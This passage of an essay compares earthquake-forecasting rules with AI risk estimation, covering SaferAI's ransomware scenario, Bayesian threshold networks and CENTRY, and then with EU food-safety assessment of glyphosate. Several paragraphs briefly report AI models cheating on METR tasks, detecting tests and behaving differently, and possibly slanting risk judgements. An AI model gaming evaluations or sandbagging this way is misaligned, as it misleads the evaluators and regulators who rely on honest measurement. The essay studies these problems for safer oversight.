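The experts regarded ETAS as a good default model and encouraged forecasters to combine several models. They favoured comparison with benchmarks, prospective testing, transparency and reproducible results, but they were wary of prescribing details and endorsed no strict requirements for models. The field still has no agreed set of tests that a model must pass before an agency uses it. *Comparative evaluation of earthquake forecasting models* (2024) proposes further mathematical tools for scoring forecasts and tries them on five models connected with the Italian system. The 20 experts were not a representative sample, as Mizrahi and colleagues state, so their agreement is only a guide to informed opinion.

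On communication, they agreed that forecasters should develop their products with the people who will use them. They disagreed on whether the models and tests should also depend on the user. One reason to adapt them is that a railway operator and a hospital care about different magnitudes, areas and periods, so a model that works well for one may work badly for the other. But the more a forecaster adapts the model to a client, the more influence the client has over the estimate.

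The seventh requirement is the furthest from being met. According to Mizrahi, researchers have yet to test systematically how best to tell people about an event that is very unlikely and very destructive. The commission had written as though social scientists already knew how to communicate such forecasts.

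## Can AI risk estimates meet the forecasting rules?

Seismologists already had a working statistical model and decades of records to test it on when the commission asked for official earthquake probabilities. AI risk modellers use methods that are less than a year old, and they have no record of the catastrophes that worry them most. How far the commission's rules can apply to AI risk estimates depends partly on how the modellers produce them.

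### From attack steps to expected harm

SaferAI, a research organisation, builds its estimates from scenarios. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply four factors for each one:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

The modellers choose a scenario and break it into these factors. They estimate a baseline for each factor, assuming attackers get no real help from AI. Then they pick a test of AI ability, ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI with a given score on that test, and combine the answers into a range for the annual harm.

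*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. One is a ransomware attack on a firm with 75 to 250 employees. A gang of about ten people breaks in through a flaw in a public-facing web application, steals data and encrypts the firm's files. It then demands money to restore the files and keep the data secret.

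Nobody has counted such gangs, so the modellers estimated the number. They assumed that 700 individuals and groups rent ransomware from its makers, and that about 200 of these are teams of roughly ten people. They then assumed that 40% of the teams attack firms of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the teams that do both break in through a software flaw. This leaves about 10 gangs, with a range from 1 to 40.

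The modellers estimated the number of attempted attacks per year in three ways. A ten-person team has the working hours for about 150. Reports of successful attacks implied about 350, and the steady income a gang needs to stay together implied 400. The modellers settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

Each attack has to get through a series of steps, which they took from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. They treated two preparatory steps as certain to succeed. Their estimates for the others, without AI, were:

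| Step | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in through the flaw | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Map the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Gather valuable data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keep control from outside | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Send the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
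| Encrypt the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Get the victim to pay | 15% | 30% | 50% |

Each percentage applies only if the previous step has succeeded, so the chance of getting from the break-in to encrypted files is the product of the first nine. With the most likely values, it is about 6.4%. Ten gangs making 200 attempts each per year would succeed about 128 times, and about 38 victims would pay. At the scenario's $100,000 ransom, the gangs would collect about $3.8 million a year. The victims' total damage would be larger because they would also lose business and have to repair their systems.

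The ranges matter more than these middle values. With every input at its low end, there would be one successful attack in twelve years, and with every input at its high end, about 8,500 a year. Both extremes are very unlikely, since all eleven inputs would have to be at the same end of their ranges. The modellers therefore use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times shows which totals are likely.

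Even the middle values are not quite consistent with each other. The modellers estimated 350 attempts by dividing the number of reported successful attacks by a success rate of about 10%. Their own steps imply a rate of 6.4%, which would have given nearly 550 attempts, above the top of their range.

### Human and simulated experts

Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks to bring AI into the calculation. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws that a model has to find, exploit or repair. The modellers ranked the tasks by difficulty. For each of five tasks, they asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate ten factors, assuming attackers had an AI that could solve that task and all easier ones. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range, then discussed their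 answers and estimated again. Each expert had to make 50 judgements, and such a process takes weeks or months.

Small increases in several risk factors multiply into a large increase in expected harm. If AI raised the number of gangs, the attempts per gang, the success rate and the damage per successful attack by 20% each (an invented figure), expected harm would roughly double, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07.

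The human experts estimated only the small-firm ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the modellers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity specialists. On the scenario both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimates of how much AI raises total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'.

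In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in October 2025 raised expected harm. In ransomware against large companies and in espionage by states, it lowered it. The simulated experts argued that immature tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. But part of the fall comes from how the modellers average a range. For a quantity with lowest value a, most likely value m and highest value b, the average is

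(a + 4m + b) / 6.

If an estimator gives a low value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a high value of 40, the weighted average is 13.5. Narrowing the range to between 8 and 12, with 10 still most likely, lowers the average to 10. The simulated experts often narrowed lopsided ranges in this way, so some estimates fell even though the best guess had barely changed.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, so their estimates fail the commission's third requirement, which allows advisories only from systems that have passed a formal qualification.

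### A network built around a threshold

Regulators often want to know whether a system has crossed a risk threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to answer this. A Bayesian network is a diagram of conditions and events, with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect. SaferAI uses one to represent the steps of an attack. According to Jackson and colleagues' account of the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling, the proposed network would instead contain everything that determines whether a threat crosses the threshold, including defences.

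An invented network shows how it works. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model can plan a major cyberattack and a 50% chance that attackers can get round its safeguards. If both are true, the chance of a major attack within a year is 10%, and otherwise it is 1%. The total is

0.2 × 0.5 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%.

The model then passes a hacking test that 80% of capable models and 10% of other models pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is capable rises from 20% to 67%, and the chance of a major attack rises to 4%. If the regulator's threshold is 3%, the estimate now exceeds it. If the developer then adds a safeguard that attackers have only a 10% chance of getting round, the estimate falls to 1.6%. Anyone who reads the network can see which entry changed and by how much.

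Real networks are harder to fill in, because an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 probabilities. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot directly show attackers and defenders adapting to each other. Under the proposal, researchers would start with small or medium-sized networks that answer a few narrow questions.

Jackson and colleagues, who include developers of both methods, report that workshop participants expected the field to need several models. Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. AI risk modellers have no scores for how well their models have predicted, so they can only compare models and see where they agree. Two models might give very different totals and still rank the same safeguard first, which would help a deployer with a limited budget. But models may agree because they share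 a mistake, for instance if both use the same language model as an expert.

### What forecasters can score without a catastrophe

An estimate would take far too long to test against catastrophes alone. Suppose one body puts the annual chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.1%. Fifty years without a catastrophe would have a probability of 61% if the first body is right and 95% if the second is, so getting through those years safely would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

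Seismologists get round this problem by testing their models on small earthquakes. Cybercrime is also frequent enough for forecasters to count incidents. In their methods paper, Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, its builders know they have to review it. However, many victims keep attacks secret, attackers rarely publish their failures, and incident reports often leave out whether AI played a part. No one has found a pattern that links small cyber losses to catastrophic ones as reliably as small earthquakes are linked to large ones.

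Modellers can also test one part of an estimate at a time. In an uplift trial, researchers give some novices unrestricted access to an AI model and compare their success at a hacking task with that of novices without it. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the trial's result with the corresponding factor in a risk model before adding the result to that model. If the modellers had assumed that AI raises the chance of breaking in to 75% and a trial found 62%, correcting the factor would lower the whole estimate by 17%. But these trials are expensive and cover only existing AI systems, and nobody can run a realistic one with a foreign intelligence service as the attacker.

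Checks on a model's internal workings take less work. Modellers can vary each input to see whether the result changes, or check whether the same factors stay important when different experts supply the values. These checks can show that a model is unstable, but not that it is correct.

Forecasts of AI's abilities can be checked within a few years, and the record so far is poor. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for experts in the relevant fields and for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on earlier questions. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated AI scores on several benchmarks, so this was not an isolated miss. If they usually expect new abilities too late, they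 may do the same with dangerous ones. Their risk estimates could still be too high, since harm also depends on attackers and defences.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration. Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and researchers directed and checked the work. According to the report, the median expert forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between surveys a year apart. Forecasts that can move this far in a year are a weak basis for risk estimates covering decades.

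### One test, two very different readings

Many risk estimates start from a measurement of what a model can do, which can itself be uncertain. For example, METR's time horizon measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

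Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments reconsider their plans when AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own. At eight hours a day, 11.3 hours is about a day and a half of work, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks. The scoring rule could therefore determine whether the same test results require a review. An estimating body would have to choose the rule before it sees the results, and it should publish the estimate under both rules if neither is clearly right.

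Leading benchmarks also often reach their ceiling within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues. SaferAI's experts estimated the risk only up to the hardest task they were given, so the method cannot distinguish between two models that both solve it.

### Lower bounds and thresholds

Many current methods may give only lower bounds on risk, according to the workshop, because modellers can cover only some of the ways harm could occur. A set of nine cyber scenarios, for example, leaves out all other kinds of attack. A lower bound can justify taking a measure, because if the risks that modellers have counted already exceed a deployer's threshold, the full risk does too. But an estimate of "at least 0.3%" cannot justify going without the measure when the threshold is 0.5%, because the full risk could still exceed the threshold.

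Other simplifications raise the estimate. SaferAI assumes that attackers can get round every safeguard on an AI model and that victims' defences don't improve. Its figure for one scenario could therefore be too high even while the nine scenarios together understate the risk from cybercrime. A body that publishes a figure as a lower bound needs to show that the true risk is at least that high.

SaferAI's main result is also an average loss rather than the probability of a defined harm. An expected loss of $10 million a year could mean $10 million of damage every year, or a 1% chance each year of $1 billion of damage. A regulator worried about disasters needs to know which. The spread of SaferAI's results measures how unsure the experts are about the average, not how much losses would vary from year to year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that some decision-makers may prefer to know the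 probability that losses exceed a given amount, and that extreme losses probably need a separate model.

The commission also wanted authorities to set action thresholds in advance and follow standard alert procedures. US aviation rules set an exact threshold, requiring that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers mostly base their thresholds on what a model can do. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to model serious risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define those methods. Two groups can model the same scenario with different structures, which makes their results hard to compare. Shared alert levels like California's would first require agreement on which harms and time periods to cover.

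### Publishing on a schedule and after events

The workshop participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally thought that updates should follow real changes in the evidence and not only fixed dates. A much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, new test results or the failure of an important assumption could each justify an update. Jackson and colleagues suggest recording every assumption and its evidence, so that the people maintaining a risk model can see which assumptions a new event puts in doubt.

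Updating estimates after events appears to conflict with the commission's rule of regular publication, since it could again let officials choose when scientists speak. Somebody has to decide whether a new attack is important enough to justify an update, and that person could delay the decision until after an election or a product launch.

The body can mostly avoid the conflict by separating publication from full review. It could publish every week, even when nothing has changed, and give the date of its last full review. It would also keep a public list of events that require an extra update within a fixed number of days. The body's staff would decide whether such an event has happened, and outsiders could check their decision against the list.

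Frequent reviews cost money. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) uses METR's time-horizon data to simulate how quickly evaluators would notice new abilities. Evaluators using the usual approach on a limited budget could notice them long after they appear. SaferAI's method partly remedies this, because experts have already estimated the risk at several levels of ability. When a new model appears, the body can test it and use these estimates to get a provisional figure the same day, before the slower expert review. That figure would still be no more reliable than the benchmark and the experts' earlier judgements.

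### Public estimates, restricted details

Unlike an earthquake forecast, a detailed model of a cyberattack could help someone cause the harm it describes. Workshop participants therefore supported tiered disclosure, in which everyone sees the main findings and only trusted technical bodies see sensitive scenarios and values. The details each authority receives might depend on its legal duties and security clearance. Participants also thought that a model's structure may often be more useful to outsiders than its exact values, which can be more sensitive.

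The commission asked for open access to probabilities, which does not require publishing instructions for an attack. A body could publish its probability and range, the definition of the harm, the reason for any change, and its past results. It could withhold the attack steps and their values from the public as long as independent testers see them. Before each forecast, the testers would receive a dated copy of the full model, as testers of earthquake forecasts do, so the body could not change it unnoticed after an event.

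Keeping details secret makes public criticism harder. SaferAI published the ransomware values above so that experts could say exactly which ones they dispute. Without those values, nobody outside SaferAI could have noticed that its success rates are inconsistent with each other. It is safer to accept restricted details when several outside groups can read them, including some that did not help build the model.

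The timing of publication is more difficult. If the body learns of a new way to hijack an AI agent, the developer may need a few days to fix it before attackers find out, and even an unexplained jump in the published risk could alert them. But until the body publishes, deployers rely on an estimate that the body knows is too low. Setting a short maximum delay in advance for all developers would limit this harm and prevent a developer from keeping a high estimate private for months by promising a fix.

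Developers also need a reason to report dangers. Workshop participants suggested legal protection for developers who disclose a risk in good faith before fixing it. This protection would have to cover only the disclosure, because developers who were also excused for the danger would have less reason to remove it.

Jackson and colleagues warn that policymakers may distrust estimates from language models even when these match those of human forecasters. SaferAI and the Automated AI Risk Outlook both ask AI systems to judge the risks of AI, which is circular. More capable systems might recognise the purpose of an assessment and slant their answers.

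### Developers can react to an estimate

Publishing an AI risk estimate can lead the developer to reduce the risk, which makes the estimate harder to score. Earthquake forecasts do not have this problem, because publishing one does not change the geological fault. Suppose a body gives a 10% chance of a major hijacking within a year, and the developer fixes the weakness the next day. If no hijacking follows, the estimate may look like a false alarm even though it helped to prevent the harm.

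The body could publish two estimates, such as 10% without the fix and 1% with it. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional forecasts because a single probability does not show decision-makers how much a measure would change the risk. But only one of the two situations will occur, so testers can never score the other estimate. They could compare many similar cases, some with a fix and some without, although developers that fix problems quickly probably differ in other ways too.

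A developer might instead lower its estimated risk without making its model safer. In SaferAI's method, a higher score on a hacking benchmark raises the estimated risk, so the developer has a reason to report a low score. It could test the model with weak tools, leave out the model's best attempts, or train the model to refuse the benchmark's tasks while attackers can still get the same help by asking differently. Workshop participants worried about gaming, under-reporting and models that behave differently when they detect a test. Sarma and colleagues recommend that outside organisations run the tests, using secret questions and frequently adding new ones.

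Attackers and defenders also adapt. One ransomware group known for encrypting its victims' files increasingly steals data without encrypting it, so a model of its old method will soon be out of date. An AI risk body would have to keep retiring parts of its model, losing some of its track record each time, whereas earthquake forecasters can reuse the same equations for decades.

### Joining the estimate to the restriction

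*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes that a single automatic system both estimate AI risk and respond to it. The paper defines AI risk as expected harm, which is the p × L of the cost-loss rule summed over all possible outcomes. It divides this risk among the data, hardware and models that an AI system uses, and gives each a risk budget, or acceptable limit.

CENTRY works in a repeating cycle. It predicts how the AI system will interact with its surroundings and compares the prediction with what happens. When they differ, it estimates which part of the system probably caused the difference, updates its estimates and adjusts its own rules for restricting the system. It can then change which data, computing resources or models the AI system uses.

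An automatic system has the advantage of speed, because it can act without a meeting. California's earthquake advisory took a day to reach field offices, and an AI agent can do much damage in less time. An automatic system also has no career or reputation to protect, which weakens the argument that an estimator responsible for the response will bias the estimate. But people still decide how to count harm and where to set the budgets, and they can make both choices to suit themselves.

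Joining the two tasks also makes the estimates less useful to regulators and other deployers, because CENTRY produces them to control one system. If CENTRY restricts a system before harm occurs, nobody can easily tell whether the restriction was necessary.

Banerjee and Raju present mathematical guarantees, including limits on how far risk can exceed its budget and how long CENTRY takes to detect a problem, but each guarantee holds only under its stated assumptions. CENTRY infers expected harm from the system's behaviour, and Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not show which part is responsible. Their basic version does not separately represent risks from human oversight, outside tools or the setting in which people use the system, so a guarantee about the inferred risk could hold while the real harm comes from one of these. The paper illustrates the method with an example,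 and its list of contributions includes no trial on a system in use.

A deployer could get much of the same speed without giving up separation. The deployer in the earlier example could program its AI agent to switch off whenever the published risk of hijacking exceeds its 0.5% threshold. The outside body would still make the estimate, and the deployer would choose its response in advance, much as California did for shocks near the San Andreas fault.

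## Food safety and the split between assessing and managing risk

Food regulators have argued for more than forty years about how far to separate the people who estimate a risk (risk assessment) from the people who decide what to do about it (risk management). In 1983 an American committee advised against moving risk assessment out of the regulatory agencies, but in 2002 the European Union gave it to a separate organisation.

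### One agency, two tasks

In the early 1980s, critics attacked US regulators' decisions on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde insulation and many other substances. An industry group and a bill in Congress proposed taking risk assessment away from the regulators. Congress ordered a study, which became the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book.

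Its committee of 14 asked agencies to keep a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessing and managing risk. An assessment should set out what a chemical does to people and which assumptions fill the gaps in the evidence, without considering the cost of a ban. The committee warned that if cost appears to influence the science, both the assessment and the decision lose credibility, even if it had no influence.

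But the committee opposed a separate organisation, for reasons it gave in the chapter *Recommendations* (National Academies Press). Assessors need to know which measures the agency is considering, because they have to calculate how much exposure would remain under each, and new measures often come up halfway through. Decision-makers need to question the assessors directly to learn how good the evidence is and how much the result depends on assumptions. A separate body might also deliver its work late or in a form that regulators cannot use. Reorganisation would cause considerable disruption and would not supply the missing data, which the committee considered the basic problem.

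The committee had also surveyed existing agencies and found no clear evidence that policy concerns influenced assessments less where the staffs assessing and managing risk were more separate. This is weak evidence against separation, because a survey would find little trace of pressure applied in private conversations. The committee took no position on separate staffs within one agency.

The committee recommended three safeguards instead of a new body. Agencies should publish a written assessment before they decide, a panel of outside scientists should review it, and standard guidelines should set in advance which assumptions assessors make where evidence is lacking. Agencies could reject the panel's criticism but would have to discuss it publicly. At L'Aquila, if a written assessment had been required before any press conference, it would have been harder for an official to announce a finding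 that the experts had not reached.

### Europe creates a separate body

British ministers told the public for years that beef was safe, although cattle were dying of BSE, or "mad cow disease". In March 1996 they announced that BSE was the likely cause of a new, fatal brain disease in people. The ministry that gave the assurances was responsible for both food safety and the interests of farmers.

The EU responded to the loss of trust with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), which created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). Article 3 defines risk management as "the process, distinct from risk assessment, of weighing policy alternatives". Article 6 requires assessors to work in an "independent, objective and transparent manner". EFSA's panels of scientists write its opinions. The European Commission and member states make the decisions and may also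 consider "other factors legitimate to the matter under consideration", so they can depart from EFSA's advice.

The separation is incomplete. The Commission asks for many of the opinions and has two members on EFSA's management board. It also draws up the list of candidates for the four seats that represent civil society and the food chain, while each member state nominates one member. Commission officials may attend meetings of the scientific panels, although under Article 28 they "shall not seek to influence discussions".

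Other rules give EFSA some protection. It can issue opinions on its own initiative, and it must publish every opinion together with any minority view. If it disagrees with another EU scientific body or a national one, the two must resolve the disagreement or publish a joint document explaining it. A similar rule would be useful for AI risk, where published estimates differ widely and readers often cannot tell why.

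### Glyphosate, from dossier to decision

Glyphosate is the weedkiller in Roundup. EU approvals for such substances expire, and in December 2019 a consortium of eight companies applied to renew glyphosate's. They submitted their evidence in June 2020. France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden made the first assessment. Their draft report of June 2021 also proposed renewing the approval, so the assessors had recommended a decision before EFSA began its review.

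EFSA invited public comments, requested more data from the companies and consulted national experts. Meanwhile, a committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) concluded that glyphosate did not meet the EU's criteria for classification as a carcinogen. EFSA adopted that finding in its own conclusion, published as *Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment of the active substance glyphosate* (Álvarez, Arena and colleagues, 2023).

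The assessors identified no "critical areas of concern", but they could not finish assessing one impurity, the risk to aquatic plants from spray drift, or consumers' exposure through crops later grown on treated fields. They did not expect that exposure to exceed safe limits. They lacked long-term toxicity data for one ingredient of the product they examined and could draw no firm conclusion about biodiversity. They found a high long-term risk to mammals in 12 of the 23 proposed uses.

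EFSA did not class the high risk in 12 uses as critical because, according to its July 2023 statement *Glyphosate*, a concern is critical only if it affects all the proposed uses and so prevents approval. This definition follows the approval rules, which require only one acceptable use of one product. EFSA's headline therefore addressed a legal question, but many readers could easily have taken it as a general verdict on safety.

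Representatives of the member states' governments then considered the Commission's proposal in two committees, and neither reached the required majority for or against it. In that situation EU law obliges the Commission to adopt the proposal, as the European Commission (2023) explained when it did so. The approval now runs until December 2033.

Scientists and politicians each made some of the choices along the way:

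| Choice | Who made it | Type of choice |
|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence justify a cancer classification? | ECHA's committee | Scientific, using criteria in EU law |
| How high is the risk to mammals? | EFSA | Scientific, with deliberately cautious assumptions because better data were missing |
| How many uses must be acceptable? | EU lawmakers | Political |
| How much harm to biodiversity is acceptable? | Nobody, since the EU has no agreed goal | Political, still open |
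| How long should the approval last? | The Commission | Political |
| May farmers spray crops to dry them before harvest? | The Commission, which said no | Legal and political |

The length of glyphosate's approval shows how a decision-maker can use an estimate without letting it settle the decision. In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/2660* (2023), the European Commission reasoned that two full assessments had found no reason to refuse approval, so new evidence was unlikely to change the result soon. But research on glyphosate had intensified and might produce unexpected results. The Commission chose ten years "to balance those considerations". No experiment could have shown that ten years was better than seven, and the previous renewal had lasted only five.

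EFSA's headline also contained no probability of harm. EU food law defines risk by the probability and severity of an effect, but in practice assessors often compare people's exposure with a dose they consider safe. A railway company with no other cheap way to clear its tracks might accept a much higher probability of harm from glyphosate than a town that could weed a playground by hand, yet "no critical areas of concern" gives both the same answer. The findings for individual uses are more helpful, but they don't state how likely harm is either.

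Separating assessment from management protects the estimate from politicians, but it also gives them someone else to hold responsible for an unpopular decision, which supporters of separation seldom mention. When the governments could not agree on the renewal, the Commission justified it by pointing to "a stringent scientific assessment".

Environmental groups challenged the renewal, partly on scientific grounds. The Commission asked EFSA and ECHA to review these objections, according to EFSA's *Technical and scientific assistance on the internal review*, so the agencies were reviewing criticism of their own work. The Commission then rejected the challenges. One group, Antidote Europe, went to the EU's General Court and lost. European Law Blog's *A Toxic Relationship?* criticises the court for examining only the Commission's refusal to reconsider the renewal, and not the renewal itself. Neither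 the Commission's review nor the court case gave the groups an assessment by scientists who had not made the first one.

### Why the cancer agency disagreed

In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Campaigners have cited the classification ever since as proof that EFSA is wrong.

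IARC was identifying a hazard, which in food safety means something with the potential to cause harm. Seismologists use the word for the probability of an earthquake. IARC's groups rank the strength of the evidence that a substance can cause cancer at all, so a substance that gives cancer to one exposed person in ten could be in the same group as one that gives it to one in ten million. EFSA has to judge whether harm is likely at the doses people receive, so IARC's "probably" and EFSA's lack of critical concerns can both be right.

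This does not explain why IARC and ECHA disagree. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) points out that ECHA also leaves exposure out when it classifies a substance. The two agencies answered nearly the same question but weighed the evidence differently. They also used different evidence. IARC relies on publicly available studies, while the EU agencies also consider unpublished studies from manufacturers. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether to trust evidence that manufacturers paid for.

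A group led by Italy's Ramazzini Institute reopened the question in June 2025 by publishing an experiment on 1,020 rats. The researchers gave the rats glyphosate or glyphosate-based products at one of three doses, the lowest equal to the EU's acceptable daily intake, and reported increases in several kinds of tumour. G4Food's *Glifosatul, din nou în centrul controversei* reports that BfR found no clear relation between dose and effect for some of the tumours and asked for the raw data.

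ECHA's committee considered the study in September 2026 and kept its earlier view, as Henderson reported in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* (2026). EFSA now has six months to decide whether the study changes its own assessment. If it takes all six, the full European response will have taken about 21 months from the study's publication. That delay may be tolerable for a chemical farmers have used for decades, but several generations of AI models can appear in that time.

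### Answers to questions nobody asked

The Red Book's committee feared that isolated assessors would produce work that decision-makers could not use. The glyphosate case contains two examples. EFSA did not assess spraying by home gardeners because the companies had not proposed it, so the Commission had to leave this common use to the member states. EFSA also could not have given a firm answer on biodiversity, even with perfect data, because it had no agreed method or goal.

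Two later reports from the same Council proposed a remedy. *Understanding Risk* (1996) argued that assessors should work out the question with decision-makers and the people affected, and revisit it as they learn more. *Science and Decisions* (2009) set out three steps. Everyone involved first agrees on the problem, the available measures and what an assessment must show to help choose between them. The assessors then do their work, and the decision-makers choose a measure. The report called for the two sides to keep talking, but insisted that decision-makers should not influence the assessors' findings.

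This answers most of the objection, since assessors can learn what decision-makers need without learning which answer the decision-makers would like. It would also have revealed the gap on home gardeners before the assessment began.

Whoever frames the question can partly determine the answer. "Is at least one use acceptable?" is much easier to answer favorably than "Which uses are acceptable?" Publishing the question beforehand, with the names of those who chose it, makes the framing visible. The estimating body should also be able to add its own questions, as EFSA can. For AI, regulators and deployers could agree with the estimating body on a list of harms, sizes and time periods, and then not interfere until the estimates are public.

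### Can an estimate be free of values?

A more philosophical objection holds that scientists cannot leave value judgements to others, because they need them to do science at all. Richard Rudner made the argument in 1953, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*:

1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist must decide when the evidence is strong enough.
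4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. Judging how bad a mistake would be is a value judgement.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be faulty. He argued that we need much stronger evidence to accept that the drug is safe than to accept that the buckles are sound, because a mistake about the drug would be far more serious. If he is right, an assessor who declares a substance "safe" has already made part of the manager's decision by judging how much evidence is enough.

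Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 by rejecting the first step. He argued that scientists should state how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether to act on it. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that may still contain live virus. How probable it must be that the batch is free of live virus depends on whether it will be given to children or animals. The scientist cannot know every use others will make of the result, so no single decision to accept the hypothesis could suit them all. Likewise, no single decision could suit the two deployers with different thresholds for switching off an AI agent.

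Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who states that the probability is 1% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 1%, so the same problem returns. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that holding a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. In practice, an estimator can reduce the problem by publishing a range, so that users can check whether any value in it would change their decision.

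Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), she described rats that had received dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of the rats' livers three times between 1978 and 1990 and reported different numbers of tumours. They had to decide whether each doubtful spot was a tumour. Counting too many leads to needless regulation, and counting too few leaves people exposed. Many such decisions are already part of the data before anyone calculates a probability.

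Choosing a model raises the same difficulty, as an invented example shows. Suppose a chemical gives cancer to 10% of rats at a daily dose of 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and people take in 0.1 milligrams per kilogram. If the effect is proportional to the dose, and people react as rats do, the risk to a person is

10% × 0.1 / 100 = 0.01%.

That would mean 5,000 cases among 50 million people. If the chemical has no effect below 1 milligram, there would be none. Researchers cannot tell which model is right by testing a few hundred rats, because they would almost certainly see no extra tumours at such a low dose under either model.

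Jeffrey's approach still helps here, because the assessor can publish both results or give each model a probability. Equal probabilities give an estimate of 0.005%, or 2,500 cases. But the assessor must also justify those probabilities, and decide which models to include and when to stop looking for others. The Red Book's solution was to fix such choices in guidelines that apply to every substance, so that an assessor cannot pick a model to suit the answer for glyphosate. Writing the guidelines still requires value judgements, but they are made before anyone knows whom they will benefit.

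Defining the harm is a harder problem for Jeffrey. A body has to define a harm before it can estimate its probability, and evidence can't establish whether it should count only deaths or also illness, dead wildlife and financial loss. The choice affects which risks look large. EFSA had this problem with biodiversity because nobody had decided what the EU wanted to protect.

So Jeffrey's reply works well for the last step, from a probability to an action. It works partly for the choice of model, if the estimator shows how much the estimate depends on that choice. It does not settle what counts as harm, which someone must decide openly before estimating begins. The Red Book's committee conceded that risk assessment "cannot be made completely free of policy considerations".

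Not every influence of values is legitimate, however. In her 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, Douglas allows values to affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but not to take the place of evidence. A scientist may ask for stronger proof of safety because lives are at stake, but an official's wish to avoid panic is not evidence that a city is safe. Given this distinction, the case for separating risk assessment from risk management still holds even if no estimate is wholly free of values.

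### The experts' other ties

Placing EFSA outside the Commission did not by itself keep it independent of the food industry. In May 2012 the chair of its management board resigned to take a post at the International Life Sciences Institute, which food and chemical companies fund. That October the European Court of Auditors published an audit of how the EU's food, medicines, chemicals and aviation agencies handled conflicts of interest. The auditors concluded that none of the four did so adequately. EFSA and the medicines agency had more developed policies than the other two, but the auditors found shortcomings in both.

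Article 37 of the EU's food regulation requires panel members and board members to declare their interests in writing every year and again at each meeting where one is relevant. EFSA publishes the declarations. An independence policy it adopted in 2017 also keeps experts off a panel for two years after certain kinds of work for companies with an interest in the panel's subject, and limits private money to 25% of the research funding an expert manages in that field.

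Disclosure lets outsiders object to a conflicted expert, but it does not reduce the expert's bias. Excluding conflicted experts does more to limit bias, but it also removes people who know the subject well, since many toxicologists have worked with industry. The Red Book would have let company employees sit on review panels, but not take part when they or their employers had a substantial interest in the substance or had taken a public position on it. AI has a similar shortage of independent specialists, so a rule against all past industry ties could leave an estimating body with few people who understand the newest systems.

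### Evidence from the applicant

EFSA depends on industry most heavily for its evidence. EU law requires a company seeking approval to show that its product is safe, so the company pays for the studies and chooses the laboratory. This spares taxpayers the expense, but it also lets the company decide what to test and gives it a reason to leave out bad results.

The glyphosate companies also had to search the published literature. Álvarez and colleagues found evidence that the companies had not properly applied their own criteria when discarding papers, and that several of their reasons for excluding studies of wildlife and the environment did not seem pertinent. The assessors added the potentially relevant papers. With these and the public's contributions, they thought it unlikely that they had missed important published evidence. But this check works only for published papers, because nobody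 can tell that a private study is missing without knowing that it exists.

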